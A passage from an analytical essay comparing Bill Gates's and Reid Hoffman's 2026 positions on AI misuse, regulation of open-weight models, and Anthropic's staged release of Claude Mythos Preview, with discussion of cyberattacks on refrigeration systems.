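Anthropic's own assessments support only part of this. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons. In November, however, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for help with novel ones, as Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in clearing its models, but it knows them far better than Gates does. A laboratory trial with 2026 models would be more informative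 than either opinion.

Microsoft also argues that companies that make DNA and similar material should screen customers' orders. These companies can check an order no matter which model the customer used or who removed its safeguards.

### The essay of August 2026

On 26 August 2026 Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words headed "The turbulent AI era is here", also titled *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said AI had improved far beyond his expectations. He also complained that the industry had ignored milestones it once said would call for more caution, such as AI that escapes its makers' control or writes recipes for bioweapons.

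The essay covers three risks: lost jobs, misuse, and AI that replaces human relationships. On misuse, Gates notes in the abridged version, *Guest essay*, that instructions for weapons were online long before AI, but AI makes them much easier to act on. Even criminals with very limited skills will be able to attack individuals, companies and governments. Most people will experience this as fraud, deepfakes, disinformation and surveillance. He also warns that the same tools will strengthen those who already have power, such as governments with autonomous weapons.

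Gates now has much less faith in using AI to defend against AI-aided attacks. A model that finds a flaw for a company to fix can also help a criminal exploit it, and nobody has managed to separate the two abilities. He adds that the best security experts he knows are scared, because attackers are gaining capabilities faster than defenders can repair the weaknesses. In July 2023 he expected AI's effect on work to be about as big as the introduction of the PC, but in December 2026, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he called the analogy with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading".

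Gates does not include personal agents in the essay's three risks or in its proposals. He describes benefits in health care, farming, public services and education, and comes closest to his old forecast when he suggests that AI could help families apply for health insurance or food aid. Serious Insights' *Bill Gates and AI Turbulence* contrasts his essay with Mark Zuckerberg's vision of a future full of personal agents, which sounds much more like what Gates was saying in 2023.

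Gates has also grown more worried about software that knows its user. In 2023 he praised the mental health agent because it would always be available and never get impatient. In 2026 he writes that AI companions could be highly addictive because they are always available and never get mad. Software that does what its user wants today can still act against that user's interests, as a companion might with a lonely teenager. The 2023 essay does not discuss this problem.

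Extracts in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026) set out three proposals from Gates. One is to reserve some kinds of work for humans, and another is to tax robots and AI tokens, the small units of text that models process. The most important, and the only one with much relevance to misuse, is to create new institutions. Each country would have a body that sets priorities across government departments. An international organisation would deal with dangers that cross borders, borrowing from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

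Gates also writes that AI companies should not take the lead, because in a democracy these decisions are not theirs to make. That partly answers his earlier question about who picks an agent's values. But he does not say in the essay what the new bodies should forbid.

### Rules for open models

Gates gave the details in his autumn interview with Klein, calling for a layer of safeguards and monitoring in every AI model to stop people from using AI to shut down economies or kill millions. Constantin reports that under Gates's proposal, open models could remain free and customisable but could run only on systems where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place.

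On 4 December Gates sent Congress a letter proposing seven steps. AI companies would have to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and regulators could enforce restrictions. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, reports that Gates also wants to prohibit the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let people remove their safeguards. The letter also calls for mandatory incident reporting, stronger cyber and biological defences, and an AI-based early warning system, according to Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*.

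Critics of this kind of regulation argue that product liability and companies' own interests are enough to keep AI safe, which Klein described to Gates as the governing view in Washington. Gates replied that drugs, aircraft and cars all face safety rules as well as lawsuits, and called it "insane" to rely on self-regulation. He is right about the worst cases, such as an epidemic, which no company could pay for or court undo. Liability is a more reasonable answer to small, frequent harms such as fake hotel complaints. TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026) predicted resistance from the many people in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration who blame "doomer" attitudes among tech leaders.

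It is also doubtful that anyone could enforce the rules. An American ban would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models, and no government can recall copies already downloaded. Gates calls for cooperation with China on cyber and biological risks, but concedes that governments move slowly, if at all, and that polarisation makes agreement harder than ever.

Some of the burden would fall on honest users. Gates himself complains that Anthropic set the filters on Mythos and Fable too high, so that people who ask about cancer get a weaker model. They can now take the question to another company, but they couldn't if the government required the same filter everywhere. And a government that checks the safeguards on people's own machines would have to look inside what Searls calls the owner's castle.

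Gates's allies also have something to gain. Fried notes that Gates endorses recent proposals for restrictions and safety standards from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies sell access to models they keep on their own servers, and powerful open-weight models are among their cheapest competitors. Gates himself has ties to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. These interests are a good reason for someone without a stake in these companies to decide which models are too powerful to publish, though they don't make the ban a bad idea.

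Even a well-enforced ban would miss most of the misuse that Gates expects people to notice in their daily lives, because he wants it to cover only sufficiently powerful models. Less powerful models can forge a photograph of a mouldy bathroom, for example.

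## Reid Hoffman: wide access to AI as a source of safety

Gates now wants to restrict the most powerful models. Reid Hoffman still wants as many people as possible to use AI early, because he thinks a society makes a technology safe by using it. He and Greg Beato make this case in *Superagency*.

In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato use "agency" to mean a person's capacity to make choices, act on them and direct their own life. "Superagency" is their term for what happens when millions of people get a breakthrough technology at the same time. Each person gains from their own new abilities and from everyone else's.

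Hoffman likes to use cars to explain how people benefit from other people's access to a technology, as he did at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025). A car lets its owner travel further, but it also lets a doctor visit a sick grandparent who can't travel. The grandparent's family benefits from the doctor's car even if it has none of its own. Hoffman expects AI to have the same effect across many more kinds of work.

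He admits that some people lose, and told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*, that cars made it harder to ride a horse down the street. His car example also leaves out burglars, who can now reach houses thirty miles away, so cars can harm people who don't have one, just as the doctor's visits can help them. Societies responded with number plates, driving licences and traffic police, so the benefits of cars depend partly on restrictions on drivers.

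Hoffman sorts opinion about AI into four camps. Doomers fear that AI will destroy humanity and want to stop its development. Gloomers think AI is inevitable but expect lost jobs, disinformation and bias. Zoomers want to build as much as possible as fast as possible. Bloomers, the camp Hoffman puts himself in, also want to move fast but take care over the risks. The scheme doesn't fit people well if their view depends on what AI is used for. Gates, for instance, is enthusiastic about AI in health care but frightened of its use in biology.

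### Release, watch, correct

The bloomers' method is iterative deployment, a term the book takes from OpenAI. A company releases a product, watches how people use it, corrects the product and releases the next version. Under this approach, lawmakers write rules for problems that appear rather than for every problem they can imagine.

Hoffman described how this might work for medical assistants in Masters of Scale's *AI's new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*, recorded in January 2026. The law would first create a safe harbour, which protects companies from liability if their assistants remind users to see a doctor if they can. People would then use the assistants, which would sometimes be wrong. Regulators could see from the data how often this happened and decide how many errors to tolerate.

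Drug makers have to get such data from trials before they sell a drug, and it isn't obvious why an assistant that gives medical advice should be different. Hoffman's reason for treating it differently is that many people have no doctor, and he blames delay for whatever they suffer in the meantime. That is a good argument in the case of someone in a village without a clinic, but a weaker one for a patient who would otherwise have seen a doctor.

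He also claims that innovation produces safety. In AI News' *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), he says cars can go faster than they once did partly because engineers invented better brakes, airbags and seat belts. But he acknowledges that the car industry resisted seat belts and the government had to mandate them. American law didn't require them in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the Model T, and by then tens of thousands of Americans were dying on the roads every year.

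Hoffman accepts more regulation than his reputation suggests. He praised President Biden's executive order on AI, under which leading developers drew up security plans and attacked their own models to find weaknesses. He wants companies to be able to tell the government which dangers they test for and what they have learned. For most harms, he wants regulators to measure results and let companies choose their methods. For example, a social network might pay little if one person saw a terrorist's video, more if 10,000 did and still more if 100,000 did, with auditors checking the figures. He opposes making software companies wait for a regulator's approval, and in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) he called for "minimal regulation" beyond measures against terrorism and cybercrime.

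### Whose side the assistant is on

*Superagency* argues that an assistant should be on its user's side. In his 2025 review, Jorge Arango quotes the hope expressed in the book for an "AI that works for us and with us", and lists designing for human agency as the first of the book's four principles. One reader on Goodreads was surprised that a book with this title mentions AI agents only in passing.

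Hoffman tried to build such an assistant himself. He told Goldman that Inflection AI set out to make a "trusted agent" with as much emotional intelligence as intellect. The founders then concluded that start-ups could not keep up in training large models, and the people who wanted to keep training them moved to Microsoft. This counts against Gates's hope that competition will keep agents loyal.

But the goal of designing for agency creates no duty. A company could sincerely pursue that goal and still take Hotel B's commission, reasoning that the money keeps the assistant free for people who couldn't pay.

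In the book, Hoffman and Beato defend a similar bargain over data, in which people give up some privacy and get something valuable in return. They argue that sharing data can empower people when a service is designed to support their agency. They propose a "private commons", in which privately run services work almost as public infrastructure. Their model is GPS, which government and industry developed together. They hope AI will become an "informational GPS" that helps people find their way without choosing the destination for them.

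Searls rejects this bargain. He wants the customer to own the agent and set the terms, while Hoffman is content for a company to run the service if its users come out ahead. Both criticize Europe's data protection law, but for opposite reasons. Searls thinks it fails to make companies respect privacy, and Hoffman thinks it discouraged Europeans from building an AI industry. GPS also supports Searls's position better than Hoffman's. The satellites only broadcast, and each receiver works out its own position, so nobody has to hand over data to use it. The tracking comes from apps that use GPS. GPS shows that a free service of enormous value need not collect data, although taxpayers rather than advertisers had to fund it.

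Critics say Hoffman pays too little attention to what companies can do to their users. The Kirkus review of *Superagency* calls ideas such as permissionless innovation "industry-friendly". At the Council on Foreign Relations, Esther Dyson, the investor who later proposed a registry of agents, told Hoffman that the real problem was predatory business models and that AI allows them to grow enormously. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that innovation tends to concentrate wealth and power unless political institutions prevent it.

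Hoffman told Dyson that rules should apply to particular uses of AI, with bans for severe, large-scale harm and perhaps warning labels for lesser harms. He wouldn't slow development in the meantime. He pointed out to Rotenberg that Apple's chief executive and an Uber driver carry the same iPhone. He also suggested audits that the government could inspect.

The iPhone shows that a mass-market product can reach rich and poor alike. But Apple decides which apps the driver may install, without giving the driver a say. A car owner can drive to any shop in town, whereas Amazon has tried to block Perplexity's and Meta's AI assistants from its store. Audits might catch the hidden commission, but they would not make Amazon admit outside assistants.

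Hoffman has money at stake in this argument. He invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he will stay on Microsoft's board until the end of 2026. Griscom's *What Could Possibly Go Right?* reprints the introduction to *Superagency*, in which Hoffman replies that he invests in AI because he believes in it. He is probably sincere, but someone who believes in a technology can still underrate the harm done by the companies selling it.

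### Terrorists, rogue states and criminals

The introduction mentions the fear that malicious people will use AI to do catastrophic damage well before any machine turns on humanity. It responds mostly with two arguments. The first is that fifteenth-century critics said printing would spread heresy and misinformation, but books became one of humanity's great resources. The second is that hostile states will build AI whatever other countries decide, so a country that holds back gives up its influence over the result.

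Printing is an awkward example because correction came so slowly. Hoffman himself told the Council on Foreign Relations that nearly a century of religious war followed the press. He concludes that people should handle the transition better this time.

In interviews he is more direct about misuse. He said in 20VC's *Reid Hoffman* (2024) that AI amplifies bad people too, and that he worried much less about robots than about Vladimir Putin equipped with AI. At Wharton in January 2025, he said everyone he works with in the industry is mainly concerned about rogue states, terrorists and other bad actors, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The same week he listed criminals who might take down the power grid among the first things to regulate.

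He is also wary of open-weight models, despite eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox. Anyone can read open-source software and fix its flaws. He argues that publishing a model's weights brings little of that benefit, because people cannot inspect weights the way they inspect code, and that someone could retrain the model to give advice on making and spreading anthrax. This argument understates what researchers learn from open weights, though he told Goldman that they do help research. His position is close to Gates's on the most dangerous models, and it is an exception to the book's call for billions of people to experiment with AI in ways they choose.

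### What the argument assumes

Hoffman and Beato write that the surest way to protect against a bad future is to steer towards a better one, because a better future makes much worse outcomes harder to reach. If hospitals, banks and ordinary people had cheap, capable AI, they would be better defended against attackers. In January 2026 Hoffman compared the situation to a boat in rapids, which the crew can steer but cannot stop.

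Wide access to AI can protect against misuse only if harms show up while they are still small, people can repair the damage and fix the weakness that allowed it, and defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

The mould fraud meets these conditions fairly well. Hotels would notice a rise in false complaints within weeks, each complaint costs them a few hundred euros, and they can photograph rooms at check-out or use AI to compare pictures. An engineered epidemic meets none of the conditions, since the first sign might be thousands of infections. Computer attacks fall between the two, and they tested the argument in practice in 2026.

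### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave roughly 50 organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model.

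Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and found a large improvement in writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. This improvement put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The gain in finding flaws was unclear because Glasswing's partners, who reported many more of them, were also spending much more on the search.

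This can be read as iterative deployment done well. Anthropic began with a small group, learned from the results, widened access and then released a version with limits. The book praises the method for making it easy to change pace when new evidence comes in.

It can also be read as a departure from *Superagency*, which calls for "equitable, hands-on access" for billions of people. For two months, some of the world's richest companies had a tool that a small hotel with an old booking system could not get. The hotel did gain when Microsoft repaired Windows, much as the family gains from the doctor's car, but nobody was searching the hotel's own booking system for flaws.

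Both readings are right, because the book combines release in steps with equal access, and the two conflicted in April. Releasing Mythos in steps helped make it safer by postponing equal access.

The three assumptions did not hold up equally well. The danger did show early, but Anthropic found it by testing the model before release, whereas iterative deployment is supposed to reveal dangers through public use. Fixing the flaws was harder. Security experts interviewed for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) had already said that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them, so listing 10,000 flaws is only the first step in fixing them.

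Epoch AI's findings raise doubts about Hoffman's third assumption. The clearest improvement was in working exploits, which help defenders prove that a flaw is serious but are more useful to attackers. If defenders gained more than attackers that spring, it was probably because they had the model first. Giving it to everyone on the first day would have removed that advantage.

The lead may also have been short. By May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies believe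 nobody can now keep such abilities from malicious users. Even so, a few months is enough time to repair the most widely used systems, and a month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early alarm looked exaggerated.

### Hoffman's response in 2026

Days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos, and the company withdrew both until July. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX 'isn't an AI company'*, reports that the government acted because of a way around Fable's safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive had raised with it. Hoffman objected that the government had followed no clear principle and had singled out a company it already disliked. But in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a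 cage match*, he said that governments should intervene against major threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism when necessary. He credited Anthropic with working hard to keep its general release from harming key industries.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year* that by December Hoffman was predicting a "cyber hurricane" for 2027. He put the chance that people will have to rewrite the internet to withstand AI at "above 0%". He still opposed slowing down, arguing that a pause does not help anyone predict the future, and wanted the most intense computing effort to go into defence.

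His example was the sabotage of supermarket refrigerators in France that October. He thought Iran had probably used open-weight models stripped of their safety limits, though he said he had no inside information. French authorities do blame a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but Iran denies it. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) describes evidence that includes Persian text and the attackers' tools and infrastructure, but nothing that points to AI, so the part about open models is a guess.

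The attacks are a warning for Hoffman's theory whether or not the hackers used AI. The first wave hit about 700 shops, ruined large amounts of food and caused at least 15 fires, so the harm was obvious. Yet in early November a second wave hit refrigeration systems in at least 11 European countries, including those at three sites of France's national blood service. A few weeks were not enough to protect everyone with similar equipment.

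More computing power for defence would help to find such weaknesses, but somebody would still have to repair the refrigerators. A butcher has no security team, and Hoffman notes that hardware is slower and harder to fix. His remedy also favours defenders over other users, as Glasswing did. Someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and a butcher is unlikely to get priority.
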